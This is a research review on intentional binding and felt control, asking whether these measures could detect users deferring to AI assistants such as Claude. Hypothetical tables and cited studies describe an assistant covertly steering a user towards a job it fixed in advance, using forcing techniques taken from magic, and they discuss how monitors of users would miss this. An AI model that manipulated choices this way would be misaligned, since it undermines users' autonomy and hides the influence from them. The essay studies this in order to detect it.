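In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's finger twitch, and the tone followed 250 milliseconds later. The twitch seemed 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the interval between them seemed to be 308 milliseconds. Haggard and his colleagues concluded that intending an action makes the action and its effect seem closer together in time.

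The clock method is slow. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues explain that each condition takes four sets of trials, typically with 40 trials per set. The method also doesn't suit tasks in which people have to look at something other than the clock.

Alternatively, participants can estimate how long the delay between action and effect seemed, a method called interval estimation. A shorter estimate counts as more binding. This method takes one set of trials per condition, but it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect shifted, and Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust. People differ in how long a quarter of a second seems to them, so an estimate means little until researchers compare it with the same person's estimates in another condition.

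### The autopilot experiment

Pilots who mainly supervise an automated aircraft can struggle to take over when the automation fails, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) tested whether automation also weakens the feeling of control. The 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in flying.

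Each participant watched a simulated aircraft follow its flight path until a second aircraft appeared in the way. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. A message 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. The participant then estimated the delay between the button press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

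The experiment had four levels of automation, and at every level the system detected the other aircraft.

| Level | Who chose the heading | Who set it | Who pressed the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| Full automation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

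Participants completed nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. At full automation they had no button to press, so they judged the delay from a green light and a sound that marked when the autopilot engaged the new heading.

Participants estimated longer delays and reported less control with each step towards full automation. Berberian and colleagues published the average estimates as a chart without exact figures. All the averages lie between 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, while a perfectly accurate participant would have averaged 1.5. The effect came from the two longer delays, and automation made no significant difference at 0.75 seconds.

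The step from "manual" to "automatic decision" most resembles taking an assistant's advice. Participants still set the heading and pressed the button themselves, but the delay seemed longer when the autopilot had chosen the heading. However, they had to enter whatever heading the display indicated, which is more like following an order than weighing a recommendation.

Berberian and colleagues correlated each participant's estimates with their ratings of control across the four levels of automation, and the average correlation was −0.84. An estimate alone still doesn't reveal how much control someone feels. One participant's estimates could rise from 1.1 to 1.4 seconds as her ratings fall from 3 to 1, while another's rise from 1.3 to 1.6 seconds over the same fall in ratings. Both correlations would be strongly negative, but an estimate of 1.35 seconds would correspond to a rating of about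 1.3 for the first participant and 2.7 for the second. A correlation across four levels of automation mostly reflects automation's effect on both measures.

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Human-machine sense of agency*, found a similar effect of automation. Their participants pressed a key when they chose to, pressed it when the computer warned them to, or let the computer press it for them. A tone followed 0.5 to 1.5 seconds later, and participants reproduced the interval while holding two or eight letters in memory. Binding was strongest when participants chose when to press the key, and it was stronger with two letters to remember than with eight.

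The effect of memory load helps to rule out the possibility that manual steering strengthened binding simply because it is more work and being busy makes a delay seem shorter. In the Bristol study, more mental work went with weaker binding. The length of the delay also affected the three conditions differently, so an experiment with only one delay could give a misleading picture of how automation affects binding.

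### Help that leaves people feeling in control

More automation does not always reduce the sense of agency. Coyle and colleagues asked 24 people to move a mouse pointer to either of two targets, while software pulled the pointer towards the nearer one. Each hit produced a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. Negative errors are underestimates, so they indicate more binding.

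| Help from the computer | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Mild help did not change binding, although participants' comments suggest they noticed the help. Medium help weakened binding significantly. High help, which carried the pointer to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse, weakened it no further. Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual decline, but they now suggest that a computer can help up to a tipping point without reducing the user's sense of agency.

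The effect also varied between individuals. Based on the reported statistics, the change between mild and medium help averaged 26 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 42. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about one person in four would have shown no loss of binding, or a gain. Some of that variation is measurement error, which would equally affect any attempt to judge a single user.

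Automation can even increase how much control people report when it improves the result. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), two groups of 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer secretly removed part of their error. At 33% automation, for example, the cursor was a third closer to the centre than the person had steered it. Participants then rated how much control they had felt, from 1 to 7. The researchers did not measure binding.

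Participants rated their control higher at 33% automation than with no automation. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those with no automation, and ratings were lower only at 95% and 100%. Participants saw where the assisted cursor went but not where their own steering would have put it, so they could easily take credit for the computer's accuracy. Knowing about the help may not prevent this. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even after the experimenters had told them about it.

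If writing works the same way, a user whose emails get better with Claude's help could feel more in control of them while contributing less.

A response from the system can also make people feel more in control without giving them any control. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. They knew that in some trials the circle would stop whatever they did. In half of those trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key, and they reported more control over stopping it when it flashed.

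The results differ when people can see the machine departing from their instructions. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm's direction was a weighted average of two commands:

direction of movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The parameter α sets how much of the steering the robot arm does, from none at 0 to all at 1. Higher values of α improved performance but lowered the sense of agency that participants reported in a survey. Collier and colleagues knew of no way to estimate the sense of agency in real time, so they suggest tracking the angle between the direction the user asked for and the direction the arm took. An equivalent for text might be how far the version a user sends departs from her own draft, though a user who asks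 for a verdict has no draft to compare.

Telling people what an automated system is about to do may make them more willing to go along with it. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues found that messages announcing the system's next action improved both acceptance and performance in an aircraft supervision task. This doesn't necessarily mean people felt more in control. In an earlier experiment with a semi-automatic robot, described in a review by Berberian and colleagues, feedback about the automation's intentions did not change how much control people felt. That depended instead on how much authority they had over the robot and how well the task went.

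### Does binding need an intention?

All the experiments on binding described so far rely on the assumption that binding reflects the sense of agency. Many researchers now doubt this, because they have found binding in people who intended nothing.

The best-known challenge came from Suzuki and colleagues in 2019. Participants in virtual-reality headsets estimated the delay between a button press and a tone. They either pressed the button themselves, watched a recording of their own virtual hand press it, or saw the button move with no hand present. As one of the researchers explains in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), if binding requires intention, watching the hand should produce about as little of it as seeing no hand. Instead, watching the hand produced as much binding as pressing the button, and more than seeing no hand. In a follow-up experiment,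 people reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand, even though binding was the same.

Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding reflects a perceived link between cause and effect, whoever or whatever the cause is. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes a model by Tanaka of how this could happen. People have only a noisy impression of a short delay. If they believe that the press caused the tone, and expect effects to follow quickly, their best guess will be shorter than that impression. For example, if the impression is 300 milliseconds, the expected delay is 150, and both are equally reliable, the best guess is 225. Two unrelated sounds have no expected delay, so the guess stays at 300.

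The same account can explain why the interval seemed longer after the magnetic pulse in Haggard's experiment. A participant whose finger twitches without warning has little reason to believe that the twitch caused the tone. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the longer perceived interval fits causal inference well and is hard to explain by intention.

A fair test must vary only intention. Kirsch and colleagues used the Libet clock in *Intentional binding is unrelated to action intention* (2019) to compare equally predictable voluntary and involuntary movements, and found no difference in binding. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues ran a similar test with interval estimation in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (2023). Participants pressed a key themselves in one condition, and in another the experimenter pushed their finger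 onto the key at a moment they could anticipate. In a third, they did not move, and the interval began with a tone or the appearance of an unlit light bulb. Each interval ended with a tone in one experiment and with the bulb lighting up in another, with 43 people in each.

| What started the interval | Average estimate, tone | Average estimate, light |
|---|---|---|
| Participant pressed the key | 287 ms | 245 ms |
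| Experimenter pushed the participant's finger | 303 ms | 238 ms |
| A tone or bulb, with no movement | 336 ms | 274 ms |

The real intervals averaged 450 milliseconds. Kong and colleagues compared the conditions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They treated a value above 3 as substantial evidence for a difference and one below 1/3 as substantial evidence against one. For voluntary and forced presses, the Bayes factor was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which is evidence that intention made no difference. The paper's title is therefore accurate, but the evidence against intentional binding is weaker for sounds, which most binding experiments use. Participants gave shorter estimates when they pressed the key themselves than when they did not move, with Bayes factors of 60.6 for the tone and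 3.3 for the light.

### The case for intention

The main reply to Suzuki and colleagues is *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024), which repeated the virtual-reality experiment three times with 26 people each. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that the original result arose because people's estimates drift towards the average of the intervals they have recently heard, which could hide a difference between conditions. Their first experiment grouped intervals of the same length together to reduce this drift. The second mixed the lengths, as Suzuki and colleagues had. The third also replaced the standard recordings of a hand with recordings of each participant's own movements.

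| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched the hand | No hand | Pressing compared with watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths presented together | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms | 64 ms shorter |
| Lengths mixed | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms | 36 ms shorter |
| Mixed, with own recordings | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms | 32 ms shorter |

People who pressed the button showed more binding in all three experiments. FORRT's database entry *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* lists this as the only replication of the original study and records it as failed.

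It is still unclear why the results differ. Presenting intervals of the same length together did not measurably reduce the drift, so Wiesing and Zimmermann's initial explanation failed. They now suspect the hand-tracking device that Suzuki and colleagues used. The advantage of pressing over watching was also smallest in the experiment closest to the original study, where the Bayes factor was 4.1, compared with more than 3,000 in the first experiment.

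Even a reliable difference between pressing and watching would not show that intention causes binding. As NeuroBanter acknowledges, someone who watches a virtual hand lacks both the intention to move and the sensation of her own hand moving. The extra binding that Wiesing and Zimmermann found could therefore come from the movement. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the participant's finger moved in both conditions, and any effect of intention was either absent or too small to detect. Both sets of results fit if bodily movement strengthens binding and intention adds little.

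*The developmental profile of temporal binding* also found more binding for people's own actions. Participants from age six to adulthood judged delays as shorter when they caused the effect than when they watched, again without moving, as the experimenter caused it. They judged both delays as shorter than the delay between unrelated events.

Both sides cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, say that it found effects of intentional action and of other factors, particularly predictability. Kong and colleagues emphasise that the size of binding in the meta-analysis depended heavily on each study's baseline. A baseline with no movement produces a larger effect than one with a forced movement, but leaves more possible explanations for it.

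At full automation in the autopilot study, participants pressed nothing and could not choose when the new heading would take effect, so the lack of movement and lower predictability could explain why the delay seemed longest. Neither easily explains the differences among the other three levels, where participants pressed the same button at a time of their choosing. Those differences are better evidence that choosing and setting the heading affected binding, but they may still reflect how strongly participants perceived the button press as the cause of the result. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the experiment as showing that automation weakens this perception of causality, which critics say is all that binding measures.

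### Ratings, practice and bad outcomes

If binding measures a feeling that also shapes people's judgements, it should usually agree with what they report. Seghezzi and colleagues cite some studies that found such agreement and others that, like Dewey and Knoblich's, found weak or inconsistent correlations. Bergström et al. (2022) add that, in research on computer use, it is unclear whether objective and subjective measures measure control in the same sense.

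The Libet clock and interval estimation, the two ways of measuring binding, may not measure the same thing. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which results from the two methods did not correlate, so a person who showed strong binding on one test could show little on the other.

Binding can also fall as people learn a task. Seghezzi and colleagues had people play a farming game in which they had to learn by trial and error how long to wait before pressing a key to harvest a crop. A tone followed each press after 300, 600 or 900 milliseconds, and players estimated the delay. The researchers measured learning by how much a player's waiting time changed between attempts, treating large changes as exploration and small ones as a sign that the player had settled on an answer.

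In two experiments with 26 people each, binding weakened as players settled, but only when the feedback was lenient enough that they often succeeded with imprecise timing. Strict feedback kept them adjusting, and binding did not significantly decline. A third experiment, with 30 people, made the tone useful for learning by pairing it with the feedback, and binding stayed about the same. A fourth, also with 30 people, compared useful and irrelevant tones and confirmed that binding fell only when the tone was irrelevant and the feedback lenient. Binding rose when the tone was irrelevant and the feedback strict, a result the researchers had not predicted and treat with caution.

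Seghezzi and colleagues suggest that binding is stronger while people work out what to do than when they apply what they have learned. By contrast, people usually report more control as their performance improves. The experiments did not test whether players' reports of control changed as their binding fell.

This makes a decline in binding ambiguous in studies of AI use over time. Suppose a programmer shows less binding in June than in January when she accepts or rejects an assistant's suggestions. She may have stopped thinking about them, which would be a warning sign, or she may have gained enough expertise to have a reliable rule for which ones to reject.

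The outcome of an action also affects binding. *It's Not My Fault* examined keypresses that led to positive, neutral or negative results, and reported significantly less binding after negative ones. Checking phrases such as "it told me to" against binding would therefore not remove the effect of outcomes on wording, because both measures would point towards less control after a failure.

### Measuring binding in a chat

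If Claude recommends on Monday that a woman leave her job and she sends her resignation letter on Thursday, a researcher would struggle to measure binding in her decision. The measurement requires an action at a precise moment, an effect that she perceives soon afterwards, and many repetitions. Berberian and colleagues used 36 trials per person and Coyle and colleagues used 144, but most people resign only a few times in their lives.

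The delay is an even bigger obstacle. The longest delay in the autopilot study was 2.25 seconds, and the review by Berberian and colleagues cites work that found binding at up to 4 seconds. The three days between Monday's advice and Thursday's letter are about 65,000 times as long as 4 seconds. Anyone who estimates that interval is remembering dates, and an error of a few hours would hide a shift of 60 milliseconds.

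Findings on how delay affects binding conflict even for delays of a few seconds or less. Dewey and Knoblich found that binding grew as the delay increased from 200 to 1,200 milliseconds. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Common intentional binding effects across diverse sensory modalities in touch-free voluntary actions*, found it at 250 milliseconds but not at 550 or 850. In the autopilot study, automation made a difference only at delays of 1.5 seconds or more. These results show no consistent trend that could be extrapolated from seconds to days.

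Some actions in a chat have quick effects, as when the user presses "send" and a reply begins to appear, or when she tells the assistant to do something and it does it at once. But binding between pressing "send" and seeing a reply would concern whether she felt that she had produced the reply, not whether she let the reply settle her decision.

Toida separates agency over a decision, agency over the bodily action that carries it out, and agency over the result, which binding research can easily confuse. Someone who picks up an object because an experimenter told her to can have full agency over the movement and its effect, but little over the decision. Similarly, the woman who resigns because Claude recommended it still clicks "send" herself and sees the letter go, so binding could be as strong as if she had decided alone.

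Evidence on whether decisions affect binding is mixed. Toida cites a study by Barlas and Obhi in which people showed more binding when they had more options, and one by Schwarz and colleagues in which having a choice changed people's ratings of their agency but not their binding. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. This is the nearest parallel to a user saying "it told me to", though a user can ignore an assistant's advice more easily than a participant can ignore an order.

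How a person operates a device can also affect binding as much as any decision does. In another experiment by Coyle and colleagues, 18 people triggered a beep either by pressing a button or by tapping their own arm. Average binding was 43 milliseconds with the button and 109 with the arm. If a user switched from typing to speaking, her binding might change for reasons unrelated to whether she deferred.

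A laboratory experiment could still test whether advice affects binding. Participants would choose between pairs of job offers, press a key to confirm each choice, and hear a tone a second later. In some rounds they would see no advice, in others an assistant would recommend one offer, and in others it would tell them which to pick. The movement, tone and delay would be the same in every round, so they could not explain a difference in binding. The assistant would sometimes recommend an offer clearly worse by the participant's own stated criteria, which would reveal who deferred. If binding weakened whenever advice appeared, even among people who rejected the advice, it would not be a measure of deference.

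If advice weakened binding by an average of 26 milliseconds, and people varied as much as in Coyle and colleagues' computer mouse experiment, a study would need about 20 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would need about 80 participants if the average were 13 milliseconds. With the same variation, about a quarter of participants would show no weakening at the larger average, and more than a third would show none at the smaller one.

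## Felt control when commanding a computer or making a steered choice

People also tell assistants such as Claude to send a letter or book a flight for them. The action can follow within seconds, which makes binding easier to measure than in a decision that takes days. In several experiments on commands and shared control, people's ratings changed depending on who had chosen the outcome, while binding stayed the same. But the participants could see who was choosing. When a magician hides that he picked a card in advance, people report a fair amount of control over the choice. An assistant that steers a user's decision could therefore leave her feeling that the decision was hers.

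### Telling a computer what to do

Didion and colleagues tested what people feel when a computer carries out their command. In the first experiment, 35 people pressed a key, heard a beep, and then heard a synthetic voice say "up", "down", "left" or "right". A square on the screen then moved in that direction. In half the rounds, participants chose the direction with an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the rest, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Each gap between events lasted 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, and participants estimated one gap per round.

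Participants judged the gap between their keypress and the beep to be shorter than it was, the usual sign of binding. They showed no binding between the beep and the voice, and judged the gap between the voice and the square's movement to be longer than it was. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference.

The first experiment included an extra beep, which few real commands involve, and gave participants no reason to care where the square went. For the second, Didion and colleagues removed the beep and had people move a ghost left or right to win or lose ten points. The 47 people in the analysis showed binding between their keypress and the computer's voice, with an average error of −41.9 milliseconds, but none between the voice and the ghost's movement, where the average error was +30.6 milliseconds (*p* = 0.059).

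Participants also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost's last movement. They mostly said they had caused it after pressing an arrow key, but not after pressing the space bar, even if the ghost had won them points. These ratings were accurate, because the space bar left the direction to chance. Binding again did not differ between the two kinds of command.

If people treat assistants the same way, a user who writes "book the 9:15 to Leeds" will probably say later that she booked the train. One who writes "get me to Leeds tomorrow" may say that Claude chose the train. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers who want users to take responsibility add friction, so that users stop and think about what they are asking for.

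The finding that people felt no agency over the outcome is uncertain. People's errors depend on how long a gap really is, so Didion and colleagues fitted a line that predicted errors from the real lengths and analysed what was left over. These leftover errors average about zero across all the gaps, however badly people misjudge time, so if they are below zero for one gap, they must be above zero for another. The second experiment therefore shows that binding was stronger for the computer's response than for the ghost's movement, but it can't show that the movement produced no binding at all.

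The two gaps also began differently, the first with the participant's own keypress and the second with the computer's voice, so the difference in binding may only reflect the bodily movement, which some researchers think strengthens binding by itself. Participants' errors for the computer's response varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 100 milliseconds. If the errors were normally distributed, about a third of participants showed no binding even for that response.

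Both experiments took place online without supervision. The computer used a scripted voice, with no language model, and it never gave advice, misunderstood a command or asked a question. Didion and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to personal agents or to commands with serious consequences. Commanding a computer is almost the reverse of deferring to one, so the experiments are more relevant to users who delegate tasks than to users who take advice.

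### Giving orders to people and robots

Didion and colleagues based their first experiment on a study of human pairs, *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014), in which a leader and a follower sat side by side. The leader pressed a key, which produced a tone, and the follower pressed a second key as soon as she heard it. In the second of two experiments, the follower's key produced another tone.

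Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap before the leader's tone and the gap before the follower's keypress. Their estimates did not differ for the gap before the follower's tone. Leaders therefore seemed to feel some agency over what the follower did, but not over its effect. Pfister and colleagues suggest that the effect may have come too late, or that leaders knew the follower had caused it.

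The evidence is modest. Leaders' estimates were significantly shorter overall in both experiments (*p* = 0.010 in each), but three of the four separate comparisons were significant only on a one-tailed test. Followers also had to react quickly during the second gap, which could have made it seem longer to them. Pfister and colleagues used the same kind of correction as Didion and colleagues. In the first experiment, leaders greatly underestimated both gaps before the correction, so errors near zero after it don't rule out binding.

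In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed. One of the keys also gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. The agent chose freely while the commander watched in one condition, and had to obey the commander's decision in the other.

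Agents estimated the gap between keypress and tone at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed, and their ratings of their own responsibility fell from 89% to 41%. Both measures showed a loss of control. The commanders' time estimates showed no corresponding gain in control, averaging 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched, with a Bayes factor of 0.23 in favour of no difference. Yet the commanders rated their responsibility for the orders at 81.5%.

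A second experiment, with 31 women, came closer to taking an assistant's advice. The agent saw an instruction from the commander on her screen in every condition, but in one condition she could ignore it. Agents showed more binding when they had this freedom. Within that condition, binding did not detectably differ between the times they followed the instruction and the times they refused. Only about 20 people did both often enough to compare, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. If the result holds for assistants, binding would be much the same in a user who always follows Claude's advice and one who often rejects it.

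The commanders in this experiment gave orders by pressing a key, then estimated the time between their own keypress and the tone. Sometimes the computer scrambled their orders at random, and sometimes the agent could ignore them. Neither changed their binding, although both lowered how responsible they said they felt. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders claim responsibility because they know they ought to feel it. That may explain the high ratings, but the ratings also fell when commanders had less influence, as accurate ratings would.

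People may feel more responsible when a machine carries out their orders. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), 48 people ordered shocks through a human agent or a simple robot that pressed the button. In a third condition, participants only passed on the experimenter's orders to a human. They felt most responsible when they commanded the robot, perhaps because they could not share the blame with it. Binding, measured in 28 of them, did not differ between conditions. No participant delivered shocks directly, so the study can't show whether binding was high or low in all three conditions.

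### Sharing control with a computer

In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) compared human and computer partners. They had 46 students use motorised arms to move a cursor on a screen and press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. The students did this alone, with another student or with a computer.

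When two partners shared the cursor, it stayed midway between their positions and the motors pulled each student's hand towards it. The computer partner picked a button at random, never switched, and moved slightly faster than most people do, so it dragged the student's hand through the press. Students reported almost no agency when this happened, but they estimated the delay at 488 milliseconds on average, compared with 495 when they acted alone.

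The table compares ratings with binding in this experiment and three of the others.

| Experiment | Conditions | What people reported | Difference in binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didion and colleagues, second experiment | Specific command; general command | Mostly caused the movement; mostly did not | None detected |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, commanders in the second experiment | Agent had to obey; computer scrambled the orders; agent could ignore them | 90%; 64%; 42% responsible | None detected |
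| Caspar and colleagues, 2022 | Commanded a robot; commanded a person; passed on orders | 86%; 76%; 56% responsible | None detected |
| Woolford and Suzuki | Alone; with a person; with a computer | 2.57; 0.24; −2.24 on a scale from −3 to 3 | None detected |

Here too, the effect depended on the length of the delay. With the computer, students overestimated the 300-millisecond delay more than they did alone (341 milliseconds compared with 314) and underestimated the 700-millisecond delay more (632 compared with 682). Woolford and Suzuki think that students simply judged time less precisely when they shared control.

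Binding did reflect felt control within human pairs. Relative to their own estimates when acting alone, students who said they had intentionally pressed the button gave shorter estimates than students who said they hadn't (*d* = 0.82). Students who tended to move first also showed more binding, which Woolford and Suzuki attribute to a leader being better able to predict when the press will happen. The computer's steady pull was also easy to predict, which could explain why binding persisted when felt control did not. An earlier experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues found weaker binding with a machine than with a person, but that machine sometimes yielded to its partner and may have been harder to predict.

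An assistant that responds quickly and consistently might therefore produce strong binding in users who have little control over what it does. Students' ratings were much better at identifying the partner that left them no control, but anyone can tell when a motor is pulling their hand.

### Choosing a card the magician has already chosen

Magicians use a technique called forcing to lead a spectator to a particular card while she believes she is choosing freely. In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn tested a version called equivoque on 101 people in a university cafeteria. The experimenter laid four cards face down and tried to steer every participant to the third from the left.

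The experimenter asked the participant to touch two cards. If the third card was among them, she removed the other two. If it wasn't, she removed the two touched cards. She then asked the participant to touch one of the remaining cards, and kept or removed it so that the third card was left. Finally, she revealed a written prediction of the card. The trick works because "touch" doesn't specify whether the participant is selecting or rejecting a card.

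Participants rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100 on average, and the impact of their choices on the final card at 53. The high freedom rating was justified because they could touch any card, but the impact rating should have been zero because their choices had no effect on the final card.

Some participants had one choice kept and the other discarded, and might have noticed the inconsistency, but they reported as much impact as everyone else and more freedom. The trick still worked when the researchers repeated it twice on the same people, and when they used objects people might already have preferences about.

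An average of 53 is hard to interpret without a comparison group that made a real choice. The cards were face down, so even someone with a real choice could not have aimed for the three of diamonds. Many participants explained their moderate ratings by saying they had only four cards to choose from. The ratings also varied widely (standard deviation of 35), so the illusion of control was probably strong in some people and weak in others.

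Pailhès and Kuhn, in *The apparent action causation*, studied the Criss-Cross force, a card trick in which the spectator cuts the deck wherever she likes, but where she cuts has no effect on which card she receives. People again felt that their action had influenced the result.

### Influencing a choice without taking away the feeling of choosing

Toida argues that these tricks expose a gap in research on agency. Intentional binding doesn't show whether someone regards a choice as her own, a relation Toida calls "authorship binding". A spectator who reaches for a card compares the cards, settles on one and moves her hand. Because she does these things herself, she has reason to regard the whole choice as hers, even if the magician has manipulated another part of it.

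Toida distinguishes forces by the part the magician manipulates. The ratings in this table come from Pailhès and colleagues, and the examples with an AI assistant are hypothetical.

| Kind of force | Card trick | Average control reported (0–100) | How an assistant could do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: makes one option more likely | Position force: the third card in a row is the easiest to reach | 82 | It describes one job first and in the most detail |
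| Interpretive: changes what a response means | Equivoque | 53 | It asks which two jobs stand out, then keeps or drops them to suit the job it favours |
| Outcome: makes the choice irrelevant | Criss-Cross force | 45 | It asks about the user's priorities, then recommends the same job whatever she answers |

People reported the most control in the position force, where their choice really did determine the card. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect actual control. But the figures come from separate experiments, and the position force is also the only one of the three where the magician doesn't handle the cards during the choice.

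Toida points out that "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided" are different claims. This matters when searching text for signs of deference, because a user whom an assistant has nudged towards a job might truthfully write the first two. Only the third would be false, and few people would write it unprompted.

Toida's paper is theoretical and offers no way to measure authorship binding, but it does make a testable prediction. Its account would be wrong if stronger influence always reduced people's sense of authorship by the same amount, whatever the technique.

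Some evidence already suggests that conversation with an AI can work like a forcing trick. Toida describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people designed a virtual environment while an AI steered them towards a preset target, using questions to narrow their options and reframing what they said. Participants still reported relatively high agency. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate manipulation in 233 people, who interacted with either neutral or covertly manipulative agents.

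People can also feel in control of a conversation when they notice the AI pushing it along. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes 22 people who talked to a chatbot called Day. They changed the subject, set boundaries and withheld replies, and half deliberately tested what it could do. One told it to stop saying random things and recalled, "I felt like I controlled the conversation". This participant may well have controlled the topics, but someone can choose every topic and still adopt the chatbot's opinion on each.

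### Felt control and actual control

Influence alone doesn't remove control. If Claude tells a user that a start-up has only three months of cash left and she turns down the start-up's offer, she has used good information to make her own decision. She has actual control if judging the options differently would have changed the result. In the equivoque trick, the result would have been the same whichever cards the spectator touched.

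This table shows how felt and actual control can combine, and what a monitor that flags users who feel little control would do in each case.

| | The user's own judgement settled it | The assistant settled it |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels in control** | She rejects two of the jobs Claude suggests and applies for a third that she found herself. *Correctly not flagged* | An assistant steers her towards a job fixed in advance, and she believes she picked it. *Missed* |
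| **She does not feel in control** | She chooses a flight and tells Claude to book it, but feels that the booking was Claude's doing. *Wrongly flagged* | She tells Claude to choose a flight and book it, and says "it picked one for me". *Correctly flagged* |

A monitor based on binding would make different mistakes from one based on ratings. The user who chose her own flight resembles the people who gave specific commands in Didion and colleagues' game. Those people correctly credited themselves with the ghost's movement in their ratings, but a monitor based on binding would have flagged them because they showed no binding. Ratings could still be misleading if the airline cancelled the flight and the user blamed Claude for the choice.

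Even a correct flag need not indicate harm, since the user who let Claude choose her flight may be happy with that arrangement.

The user who was steered is harder to detect. She would answer a question about her control in much the same way as the user who found her own job, so a stricter cut-off would flag both. Daily users who say chatbots give them more control could also belong in either group.

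Researchers can detect steering across a group by randomly assigning which option the assistant promotes. Suppose 100 people each choose between four equally attractive jobs, and 70 choose the one the assistant promoted. About 25 would have chosen it anyway, so the assistant changed about 45 people's decisions. But the researchers couldn't tell which 45 of the 70 they were, and the participants probably couldn't either. A company that wanted to protect such users would have to examine what its assistant was promoting and how, because the users' own accounts would provide little evidence of steering.

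## Signs of deference in Claude.ai and companion chat logs

Chat logs record what people write when they ask an assistant what to do, and sometimes what they write after doing it. Sharma and colleagues looked for both in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In about 1 conversation in 114, the user handed over enough personal decisions or messages to face a moderate or severe risk of acting against their own values. Signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in about 1 in 5,600. The second figure is almost certainly too low, because it includes only users who noticed the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations with companion chatbots and found that both people and programs could recognise deference in individual messages fairly well. Neither study could follow users outside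 the chat, so both are better evidence of deference than of harm.

### How Claude rated the conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer site Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%.

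A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on seven scales. Three of them measure what the researchers call disempowerment potential:

- Reality distortion potential is high when Claude confirms a user's false or doubtful beliefs.
- Value judgement distortion potential is high when a user relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong.
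- Action distortion potential is high when a user hands over decisions or personal messages to Claude.

The other four scales measure "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state.

Finally, Opus 4.5 described the behaviour in each conversation, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers could then study patterns without reading users' messages.

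Action distortion potential is the scale closest to deference. A "moderate" rating usually requires a user to ask what to do at least three times in one conversation and get specific instructions in reply. The scale covers only matters that involve the user's values. Having Claude write a student's science paper is rated "none", while having it write an ethics paper is rated "mild".

### Potential and actual disempowerment

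Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents her position and she submits it, she has acted against her values, although she understood the facts and could have written the comment herself.

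Because a conversation seldom reveals what the user values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which is whether the conversation gave Claude the opportunity to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. The disempowerment becomes actual if the user then adopts a false belief, or judges or acts against her own values.

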